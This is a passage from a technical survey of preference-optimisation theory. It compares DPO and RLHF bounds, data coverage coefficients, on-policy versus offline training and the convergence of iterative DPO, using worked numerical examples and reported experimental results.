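
Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) followed the pattern. An existing harmlessness model supplied the true reward. When the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF with this reward did better than online DPO. When they froze none of the policy's layers and replaced the accurate reward model with one in which they had trained only the last block and output layer, online DPO did better.

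### What each method's bound adds

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give bounds with explicit terms for linear reward models and log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features up to a constant for each prompt. They measure the reward lost against the highest-reward policy $\pi_{\text{opt}}$, without counting the KL penalty. Here $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy parameters:

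| Source of the loss | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty during training | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| Finite data | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| True reward is not linear | $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ | the smaller of $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)$ |

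The first two rows, which omit constants and coverage factors, apply when the reward is realizable. The third row gives the extra term when it is not. Here $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the largest error of the best linear reward, and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear approximation to the optimal regularised policy $\pi^*$. RLHF's extra term does not change with more data. Nika and colleagues argue that lowering $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ can shrink DPO's extra term, provided the divergence between $\pi_{\theta^*}$ and $\pi^*$ stays bounded.

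That condition matters because $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ equals the regularised value that a policy $\pi$ loses relative to the best policy $\pi^*$. In the example with rewards 12, 12 and 0, every policy in the class gives the bad response a probability of at least 11.7%. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\pi^*$ stops producing that response, the divergence grows like $1/\beta$, and the product tends to 1.4 instead of zero. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that some log-linear policy is optimal for the regularised objective. It therefore compares a weak reward model with an adequate policy class, which should favour DPO, and does not cover weak policy classes.

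### Aiming at a weaker benchmark

One can also prove a guarantee against a weaker benchmark. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) does this for a family of offline methods that includes DPO and IPO. An earlier lower bound shows that these methods cannot in general reach the equilibrium of a game between policies, which is a natural goal when no single score can explain the preferences. The paper instead uses the loss to define its benchmark. For every pair of responses, the benchmark policy's log-ratio must minimise the expected loss under the true preference probabilities for that pair. With DPO's loss and Bradley-Terry preferences, this benchmark is the usual optimal policy.

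Their theorem bounds the KL divergence from this benchmark to the trained policy. The bound depends on how far the training objective is from its minimum, how well the data covers the benchmark's responses, and how much the loss curves around its minimum. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss is flatter around its minimum when the votes strongly favour one response. IPO also gave better results than DPO in a small summarisation experiment.

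The theorem does not assume a Bradley-Terry model, but it still assumes a form of realizability, in which a single policy in the class is the best fit for every pair at once. This assumption makes the benchmark independent of the sampling distribution. It fails in the example from Gopalan and colleagues, where each of the three pairs is best fit by a different value of $\theta$. An appendix relaxes the assumption to require only an approximate fit.

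Another attainable benchmark is the policy in the class with the highest regularised value. In the same example, it scores 2.15, the best policy of any kind scores 2.31, and DPO trained mostly on comparisons between responses 1 and 3 scores 1.76. Of DPO's total gap of 0.55, about 0.16 comes from the size of the class and 0.40 from the loss function and the choice of pairs. A developer could correct the second part without a larger model, but a bound on the gap to the best policy of any kind doesn't separate the two parts.

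### When the reference policy outweighs the votes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, find a different failure, which has nothing to do with model capacity. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the response it beat. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, this requires

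$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} \;>\; -\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the sky question has two possible responses, A and B, 80% of annotators prefer A, and $\beta=1$. The condition holds if the reference policy produces A more than 20% of the time. If the reference policy produces A 1% of the time, the optimal policy still produces it only 3.9% of the time.

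Yang and colleagues call the policies in between an undesirable solution space. A policy that produces A 30% of the time has improved on the reference and can have a lower DPO loss, but it still produces B more often than A. The gradient also weakens as A becomes more likely. A comparison in which A was preferred has a weight of 0.5 at the start, but only 0.01 once A reaches 50%.

Their equivalence theorem is stronger than the example supports. With exact vote shares, minimising DPO's loss gives A a probability of 3.9%, the same as RLHF, even though the condition fails. The two methods give different results when the data records one winner per pair and a flexible network can keep widening the ratio. Otherwise, the disagreement is between the annotators and the KL-regularised objective, which weighs their votes against the reference policy. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this disagreement. At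 $\beta=0.1$, the reference policy could give A a probability of one in a million and still satisfy the condition.

The proposed repair, Constrained Preference Optimization, changes the objective by adding a constraint that pushes the policy to rank preferred responses first in absolute terms. One variant needs no reward model, and Yang and colleagues prove it equivalent to RLHF with the same constraint. The method's proof allows for an approximation error $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ in the policy class, so a model that cannot represent the constrained optimum still falls short of it.

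### Do large networks make realizability true?

Yang and colleagues expect this approximation error to be small for overparameterised networks, with good reason. The failures above come from policy classes with one adjustable direction, whereas a language model has billions of parameters and can fit almost any consistent set of targets on 15,000 training pairs. The GPT-2 experiments had to freeze half of the policy's layers to create a weak policy class.

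A close fit to the training pairs shows only that $\hat L$ can be small. The error $e$ concerns every pair that the sampler might produce, and a network that memorises its training pairs may be wrong on the rest. Enlarging the class lowers $e$ but raises $\ln N$, which is already large enough to make the second term of Theorem 4.5 vacuous for adapters of the size used with iREPO. Few people would expect the best policy to be in a class small enough to avoid this problem. If we justify realizability by the size of the network, the finite-data part of this bound is therefore useless.

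Training also searches only some of the policies that the network can represent. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a restriction of the policy class, because a short run can only reach parameters near the starting point. iREPO makes a single pass at a low learning rate, so it may stop far short of a policy that matches one-sided votes at $\beta=0.001$, even if the network can represent that policy.

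Collecting many votes on fresh pairs would test the gap directly and also give an upper bound on $e$. If a trained policy's log-odds have a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on those pairs, then $e$ is at most about 0.1, because $e$ is the smallest error of any policy in the class.

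## Does another round of training shrink the gap?

With the same numbers of pairs and annotators, another round of iREPO can improve the bound of Theorem 4.5 mainly by lowering the coverage coefficient $C^{(t)}$. Le and colleagues do not prove that the coefficient falls, and it could rise. For example, if 20% of the population prefers response B but all three annotators happen to choose A, the trained policy may almost stop producing B, leaving hardly any comparisons in the next round's sample that could correct the mistake.

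### Covering every policy, the best policy or the features

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well data from the reference policy covers another policy $\pi$ by the average probability ratio

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

A guarantee may depend on this coefficient for the best policy only, or on its largest value over all policies. These can differ greatly. Suppose there are three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, $\beta=1$, and the reference policy gives the worst response once in a million attempts and the other two equally often. The best policy gives the middle response 27% of the time and the best response 73% of the time, and its coefficient is 1.2. The largest coefficient is a million, for a policy that always gives the worst response.

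Feature coverage assumes that the implicit reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length or tone. Votes on some responses then help to determine the weights, which fix the rewards of all the others. The sampler only has to vary every combination of features enough for its weight to be estimated from the votes. The coverage coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which every weighted sum of features has at most $C$ times as much variance under the best policy as under the sampler. With exact labels, this is the $C^{(t)}$ of Theorem 4.5, restricted to errors that are weighted sums of the features.

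In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and a uniform reference policy, a sampler that never produced the best response had an infinite coefficient. The same sampler has a coefficient of 1.7 if the implicit reward must be proportional to a single feature with values 0, 0.5 and 1, because comparisons between the two worse responses are then enough to learn the feature's weight.

### Why DPO needs the data to cover every policy

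Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study offline DPO when its implicit reward is accurate on average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference policy. If no policy gives any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times its probability under the reference policy, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

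The proof compares the reward error on a response from the best policy with the error on a response from the trained policy. Nobody knows in advance what the trained policy will produce, so the data has to cover any response it might give.

They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without this condition. In their counterexample, the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses. If $\beta=0.1$ and the implicit rewards of these two are both 0.01 too low, each has $e^{-0.1}$ times its correct probability, so together they account for 90.5% of the trained policy's output. The other 9.5% goes to the third response, which the reference policy never produces. The KL penalty and the loss in value are therefore infinite, even though the implicit reward is off by only 0.01 on all the data.

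A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the penalty is finite, but the bound can still be too large to be useful. If the reference policy produced the third response once in a million attempts, the error on that response would hardly affect $\varepsilon$, and $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ would be about 10,000. For a 500-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 50%, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{150}$.

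RLHF needs less coverage from its data. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so the data only has to cover policies within that distance. This is still demanding, because the best policy for such a reward model can make a response up to $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which is about 500 million times for $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

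The advantage comes from sampling the current policy to compute the KL penalty, which requires no new preference votes. Song and colleagues add such a penalty to DPO and call the result HyPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49.

New votes can also correct the error in the counterexample. The trained policy produces the third response 9.5% of the time, so it appears in about 18% of pairs in an on-policy round. If it is a bad response, annotators can now vote against it.

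### A penalty that measures coverage

Offline training can also avoid the problem with a different penalty. The method of Huang and colleagues, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation or $\chi$PO, replaces the log-ratio in DPO's loss:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The extra term corresponds to a penalty on the average ratio, which is the coverage coefficient $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$. This coefficient limits how much the reward error can grow when responses come from $\pi$ instead of the reference policy. The penalty therefore discourages policies whose rewards cannot be verified from the data. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty allows the optimal policy to make a response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. The new penalty limits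 this factor to about 11, up to a constant.

For a suitable $\beta$, the expected reward of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of that of a comparison policy $\pi$ by at most order

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and implicit reward differences never exceed $V_{\max}$. Only the comparison policy's coefficient appears. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimum under the new penalty. The best $\beta$ also depends on $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$, which the developer doesn't know. A choice of $\beta$ that ignores it gives a weaker bound, with $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ outside the square root.

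This protects a developer from trusting rewards that the data does not support, but it cannot supply the missing data. If the reference policy rarely generates the best answers, $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ is very large for the policies that do, and the guarantee is useful only for comparisons with worse policies. Reaching the best answers then requires a better sampler.

### When the sampler improves by itself

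In one simple case, *mirror descent*, coverage never gets worse. Each round multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ a step size, then rescales the probabilities to add to one. The highest-reward responses get the largest factor, so their total probability $p$ never falls. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) measures coverage by the average of $1/p$ over prompts and proves that this average never rises. For three equally likely responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\eta=1$, $1/p$ falls from 3 to 1.5 after one round and 1.15 after two.

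That result assumes exact updates. With a finite number of votes, an update can move in the wrong direction, so a proof has to show that the errors are small enough for coverage to improve anyway. Kim and colleagues do this for on-policy DPO. Each response has a known vector $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ features, with length at most 1, and the policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}.$$

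Such policies are called linear softmax policies. Training starts at $\theta=0$, and the best policy has parameters $\theta^*$. Let $C(r)$ be the largest feature-coverage coefficient of any policy with parameters within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the annotators vote with exactly the population's probabilities.
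- The best policy is in the class, with $\theta^*$ at most a distance $R$ from the starting point.
- Every combination of features varies under the best policy, with variance at least $\lambda>0$. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, $\lambda$ cannot exceed $1/d$.
- $C(r)$ grows regularly with $r$. Replacing it by $e^{2r}$ always satisfies this condition.

The distance $R$ depends on $\beta$, because $\theta^*$ has to produce the reward differences divided by $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ doubles $R$ and can square the coverage coefficient.

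### What a fixed dataset cannot do

Kim and colleagues first prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting policy. Whatever the method, there are problems in their class for which its expected error in $\theta$ is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(R)}{n}}.$$

In the hard problems, the best policy is close to uniform, but the starting policy rarely produces some responses. Suppose one such response appears in about one pair in 22,000. Estimating its reward to within 0.1 takes on the order of $1/0.1^2=100$ votes on pairs that include it, which means collecting about 2.2 million pairs. With far fewer pairs, no loss function can give that precision, because the data doesn't contain enough information about the response.

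The bound applies to data from the starting policy. If another model generated the responses, that model's coverage replaces $C(R)$ and may be much better.

### One round, then many

Suppose the current parameters are within distance $r_k$ of $\theta^*$, and the next batch has $n$ comparisons. The one-step result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new parameters are within a distance $r_{k+1}$ given by

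$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\,\beta^2\,n}\;C(r_k)\,\ln\frac{9\beta R n}{\delta},$$

provided this distance is no more than $R$ or $1/(2\beta)$. This is the version for ordinary Euclidean distance.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 4.5, except that it converts an error in predicted votes into an error in log-odds, rather than the reverse. Maximum likelihood makes the average error in predicted votes small on pairs from the current policy. Converting this into an error in log-odds requires a lower bound on the slope of the logistic curve, whereas Theorem 4.5 used only the upper bound of 1/4. The curve is nearly flat for very one-sided pairs, so a large error in log-odds barely changes the predicted vote, and this introduces the factor $e^{4\beta R}$. The coverage coefficient then converts the error on the current policy's pairs into an error on the best policy's pairs,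 and $\lambda$ converts that into a distance between parameters.

The result can now be applied to its own output. If $r_1$ is smaller than $r_0=R$, the new policy lies in a smaller region around $\theta^*$, and in that region the worst coverage is $C(r_1)$ instead of $C(R)$. The next batch is more informative, so the region shrinks again. Theorem 3.2 follows these regions through $K$ rounds of $n$ comparisons each. For a chosen factor $\eta<1$, let

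$$\xi_n = \frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\,\eta^2\,n}\ln\frac{9\beta RKn}{\delta}.$$

If $n$ is large enough that $\xi_n \lesssim 1/C(R)$, and under mild conditions on $R$ and $C(R)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_K\,\|\,\pi^*) \;\le\; \|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \max\!\Big(\frac{e^2}{\beta^2}\,\xi_n,\;\; R^2\eta^{2K}\Big).$$

The second term in the maximum shrinks by a constant factor each round. The first depends on the batch size, and further rounds cannot bring the bound below it. This bound limits the value lost, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence on the left, whereas Theorem 4.5 limits only the error in predicted votes.

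### A worked example

Let $R=5$ and let the coverage coefficient be as large as the general limit allows, $C(R)=e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The target is a distance of $\varepsilon=0.1$. Ignoring constants, logarithms of $n$ and the number of features, an offline learner needs

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{22{,}000}{0.01} \approx 2.2\text{ million}$$

comparisons. On-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is 2,500, and

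$$C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon} = 22{,}000\times3.9 \approx 86{,}000.$$

The one-step result shows where the saving comes from. With $\beta$ of order $1/R$ and constants ignored, it becomes $r_{k+1}^2 = R^2\,C(r_k)/n$. With $C(r)=e^{2r}$ and batches of 25,000:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 22,026 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 4.69 | 11,926 | 3.45 |
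| 3 | 3.45 | 999 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.03 |

The first round achieves little, but it halves the coefficient. Four rounds use 100,000 comparisons and reach the target, whereas with all 100,000 comparisons drawn from the starting policy, the lower bound is about 0.47. Batches of 20,000 would fall below the batch-size threshold. The distance after the first round would be 5.2, which is no improvement, so the theorem would guarantee nothing however many rounds followed.

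Equal batches are also wasteful. In this example, halving the distance takes about 88,000 comparisons at a distance of 5, 780 at 1.25, and 3,700 at 0.2. Kim and colleagues prove that when coverage grows this fast with distance, a developer can use large batches at the start and end and smaller ones in between, with about the same total as for one large batch at each end.

The constants matter when estimating how many comparisons a real training run needs. With 100 features, $\lambda=1/100$ (the most favourable possible value), $\beta R=1$, $\eta=1/2$, $\delta=0.05$ and the same coverage coefficient, the theorem requires about $10^{14}$ comparisons per round. The lower bound has unstated constants too, so the two results establish how the required number of comparisons grows as the target error shrinks, but not which method needs fewer for a given model. Both methods also need on the order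 of $C(R)$ comparisons before they learn anything useful.

### Exact scores instead of votes

Kim and colleagues also analyse a version that replaces votes with score differences from a reward model. With a squared loss and a fixed reference policy, this version uses the same loss as iREPO with exact targets. Their analysis is therefore the closest thing to a multi-round theorem for iREPO, although it doesn't cover noisy panels. The statistical error falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ because the labels contain no sampling noise. More rounds don't remove the error from the reward model itself.

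For linear policies, a single round with enough pairs recovers $\theta^*$ exactly from such scores, which matches the earlier finding that iREPO with exact targets needs only one round. The multi-round theorem therefore concerns more general policy classes, and must assume that coverage improves in a regular way as the average error falls.

### Convergence in two rounds

If poor coverage is the obstacle, a developer could deliberately choose informative comparisons. Kim and colleagues draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses. They compute this distribution before training, using only the features and no votes. It is based on G-optimal design, a method from the theory of experiments that picks measurements to minimise the largest prediction variance.

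The first round's votes on the fixed half ensure that the new policy covers the best one well, so the second round gives an accurate estimate. Each round needs about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, and neither $C(R)$ nor $\lambda$ appears. For 10 features, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 25,000 per round, even if the starting policy almost never produces the best response. This figure can't be compared directly with the 86,000 above, because the error is weighted by how much each feature varies under the best policy.

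However, this method requires the developer to know the features of every possible response and solve a design problem for every prompt. Nobody can list all the 500-token answers to a question, and annotators may be unable to judge the strange texts the design could select. The paper's language-model experiments do not include this method.

### What happened with language models

The experiments test ordinary on-policy DPO. In one, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote summaries and a larger reward model labelled them. Over five rounds, the on-policy version improved quickly in win rate and reward. The offline version made five passes over the first round's data, and after the first pass it got no better or even got worse.

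In the other, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as annotator. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions that corrects for judges' preference for long answers:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.97 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83 |
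| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44 |

These results agree with the theory but don't test its main claim, which compares methods given the same number of labels. In the summarisation experiment, on-policy DPO received new labels in every round, while offline DPO reused the first round's labels, so part of on-policy DPO's advantage may come from having more data. The experiments also didn't measure coverage. On TruthfulQA, offline DPO scored higher than on-policy DPO, 57.2% to 55.5%.

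### Which pairs to compare

The choice of which responses to compare also affects how fast training converges. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves this for an idealised version of DPO in which every response has its own parameter and the gradient is exact. If the sampler picks responses uniformly, the error in the log-odds of a pair after $T$ gradient updates is at most $0.588^T$. With the paper's mixed sampler, it is at most $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$. After five updates, these bounds are 0.07 and about $2\times10^{-7}$.

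The first rate is linear convergence, where each update removes a fixed fraction of the error, and the second is quadratic, where each update roughly squares the error. An example with three responses proves that uniform sampling cannot in general converge faster than linearly.

The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve. DPO's gradient depends on the error in the predicted vote, not in the log-odds. An error of 0.1 in log-odds changes the vote by 2.5 percentage points near a 50% vote, but by only about 0.9 near 90%. Uniform sampling therefore corrects pairs with one-sided votes more slowly. The mixed sampler compares these pairs more often, which evens out the corrections. With the right step size, the part of the new error proportional to the old error then cancels. Because the true rewards are unknown, the sampler uses the policy's implicit rewards to find one-sided pairs.

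These rates count gradient updates, whereas Theorem 3.2 counts rounds of data collection. Computing an exact gradient would require unlimited votes on every pair, so the rates measure how fast optimisation converges, not how many comparisons it needs. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed samplers bring the error within a small multiple of the noise level.

For language models, the mixed sampler uses the current policy in place of the uniform distribution and approximates the rest of the mixture. After three iterations on a safety dataset, the win rates over the reference model were 73.3% for vanilla DPO, 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 80.7% for the mixed sampler. On a second dataset they were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%, and the difference between on-policy DPO and the mixed sampler was smaller than the variation between training runs. The same reward model labelled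 the training pairs and scored the results.

### When another model's responses work better

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently outperforms offline DPO. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that this depends on the model. They gave each model two rounds of DPO and tried every combination of on-policy pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent:

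| Round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Offline, offline | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Offline, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, offline | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 did better with on-policy data in both rounds. Zephyr did best when it started with offline data, the responses from other models, and then switched to on-policy data. In the first round, offline data raised Zephyr's score by 12.7 points and on-policy data raised it by 5.6. Phi-2 did slightly better with offline data throughout, but its scores are so low and so close together that chance could explain much of the difference. In further tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with offline data.

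Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs diverse responses, because its own rarely include good ones. Once it can write good responses, it gains more from high-quality pairs. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. In the first round, these raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round raised the score by 8.6 points with Llama-3's responses, 3.0 with more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 with on-policy data.

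A proposed rule lets developers choose between on-policy and offline data before training. They compare the model's own responses with those in the dataset, and use on-policy data if the model's responses win more than half the time. Llama-3's responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and the rule gave the right choice for the first round for all three models. After an on-policy first round, Zephyr's responses won 58%, so the rule favoured on-policy data again, but offline data helped more.

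These results are consistent with the lower bound of Kim and colleagues, which concerns a dataset sampled from the starting policy. UltraFeedback may cover good responses much better than an untrained Zephyr does. Coverage could also explain the switch between rounds. Training on other models' responses may bring Zephyr to a point where its own samples are informative, and on-policy training can then continue from there. iREPO's experiments use the same order. Neither study measured coverage, so this is an interpretation.

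### From linear policies to transformers

For linear softmax policies, the guarantee on coverage improves from round to round if votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the features are known and the batches are large enough. If two such policies have parameters within distance $r$, no response's probability differs between them by more than a factor of $e^{2r}$. The proof depends on this bound, which nobody has established for transformers. Under this bound, a policy with parameters close to those of the best policy covers it well, even on responses that never appeared in the data.

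In a transformer, a small change to the parameters can change the probability of a long response by a large factor, and different parameters can produce the same policy. Training controls the average error on sampled pairs, but this barely constrains the error on rare responses. In their analysis of general policy classes, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a small average error is compatible with a large probability ratio, so they assume that coverage improves regularly instead of proving it. They note that smooth reward functions would be enough, but don't show that language models meet this condition.

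The linear case also has a convex loss, so standard methods can find the minimum, and its features stay fixed while the policy changes. Full training of a transformer has neither a convex loss nor fixed features. Annotators whose preferences differ from the population's pull the policy towards their own.

The batch threshold is a practical problem too, because nobody can compute $C(R)$ for a large network. If scores stop rising, a developer cannot tell whether the batches are below the threshold or the performance gap has reached the minimum that the batch size allows. Larger batches address both problems, at least in the linear theory.

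## Do the rounds settle, and on what policy?

Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO approaches the best policy, while Le and colleagues assume that the policy hardly changes in some round (Assumption 4.3). Whether such a round occurs depends on how the developer sets the reference policy between rounds and whether the annotators' preferences are consistent with each other.

### A fixed reference or a new one each round

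iREPO and the on-policy DPO of Kim and colleagues both keep the original starting model as the reference in every round. In another common design, the latest model also becomes the next reference, which *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes as typical of iterative DPO. The KL penalty then keeps each policy close to the previous one, but not to the starting model.

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and every round fits them exactly. With a replaced reference, the closed form for the best policy gives

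$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_K(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{K r^*(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each round multiplies the policy by the same reward factor, so $K$ rounds with penalty weight $\beta$ give the same policy as one round with $\beta/K$. If the best response scores $\Delta$ higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ per round. In the limit, the policy produces only the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie for best, they keep the relative proportions they had in the starting model.

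In the sky example, the starting model produces response A 40% of the time, 80% of annotators prefer A, and $\beta=1$:

| Rounds with a replaced reference | Probability of A | Expected reward | Loss on the original KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0.55 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 72.7% | 1.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 91.4% | 1.27 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 1.35 | 0.232 |
| Limit | 100% | 1.39 | 0.318 |

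With a fixed reference, the policy would stay at 72.7% from the first round on. If the reference is replaced, the policy reaches the KL-regularised optimum and then moves past it. By the third round it falls short of the optimum on the KL-regularised objective by almost as much as the untrained model does, and in the limit it falls short by more, although its expected reward rises throughout.

### Convergence or degeneracy?

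He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat this limit as the goal, defining the optimal policy as the one that always gives the highest-scoring response, with no KL term. They prove that for plain iterative DPO with unlimited data, the gap between the expected reward and the maximum shrinks as $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

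A short argument explains the rate. After $K$ exact rounds, the policy maximises expected reward minus $\beta/K$ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. Always giving the best response is one of the policies it competes with, and the KL divergence of that policy is $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability of the best response. The reward lost therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{\beta\log(1/p_0)}{K}.$$

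In the sky example, the bound after three rounds is 0.31 and the actual loss is 0.03. For a 500-token answer in which each token has a probability of 50%, $\log(1/p_0)$ is about 347, so at $\beta=0.1$ the bound takes about 350 rounds to fall below 0.1. If the best response leads every other by at least $\Delta$, convergence is much faster in the long run, and He and colleagues prove that the total variation distance to the limit shrinks exponentially in $T\Delta/\beta$.

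With $N$ comparisons per round, both theorems add a statistical error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(T+1)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\kappa_t\,\log(T|\Pi|/\delta)}{N\beta^2}}.$$

Here $\kappa_t$ is a coverage coefficient with the square of round $t$'s sampling probability in its denominator. If the starting policy gives the best response once in a thousand attempts and the final policy nearly always does, $\kappa_0$ is close to a million. If the coefficients stay constant, this error grows roughly in proportion to $T$, so adding rounds reduces one part of the bound and increases the other. With the best choice of $T$, halving the total bound takes about sixteen times as many comparisons per round.

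The assumptions also conflict. One requires the policy class to contain the exact update of every policy in it. Another limits $\beta\log(\pi/\pi')$ to a fixed range for all policies in the class. But repeated updates push this log-ratio beyond any limit, unless all responses have the same reward. Giving each round its own class of policies close to the current one would probably repair the proof.

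The acceleration in the title is a momentum step, which extends each update by a fraction of the latest change in log-probabilities. With exact fits and a fraction of 0.3, three rounds multiply the starting policy by $e^{3.69\,r^*/\beta}$ instead of $e^{3r^*/\beta}$. Plain iterative DPO would reach the same policy with $\beta$ reduced by about a fifth.

Kim and colleagues regard the same limit as a failure. They call the replaced reference "flawed" because the policy misses the KL-regularised target and comes to imply preferences that are too extreme. Measured against the starting model, the policy in the sky example implies an 80% vote for A after one round and 98.5% after three, while the population's preference is still 80%.

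Their simplest remedy is a fixed reference. Another remedy replaces the reference but subtracts from the reward what the policy has already learned, $c\log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$, for some weight $c$ between 0 and $\beta$. Let $L_k$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$, ignoring terms that depend only on the prompt. Then

$$L_{k+1} = \Big(1-\frac{c}{\beta}\Big)L_k + \frac{r^*}{\beta},$$

which settles at $L=r^*/c$. This is the best policy for a penalty weight of $c$, and with $c=\beta$ the policy reaches it in one round.

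The disagreement is about the purpose of the KL penalty. If the scores are right and the penalty only keeps each update small, a policy that concentrates on the best response is the desired result. If the penalty protects against errors in the scores, replacing the reference each round gradually removes that protection. When round $t$ fits a reward $r_t$ instead of $r^*$, the final policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{\sum_t r_t/\beta}$. Independent random errors partly cancel in this sum, but a bias that recurs in every round accumulates as fast as the true reward.

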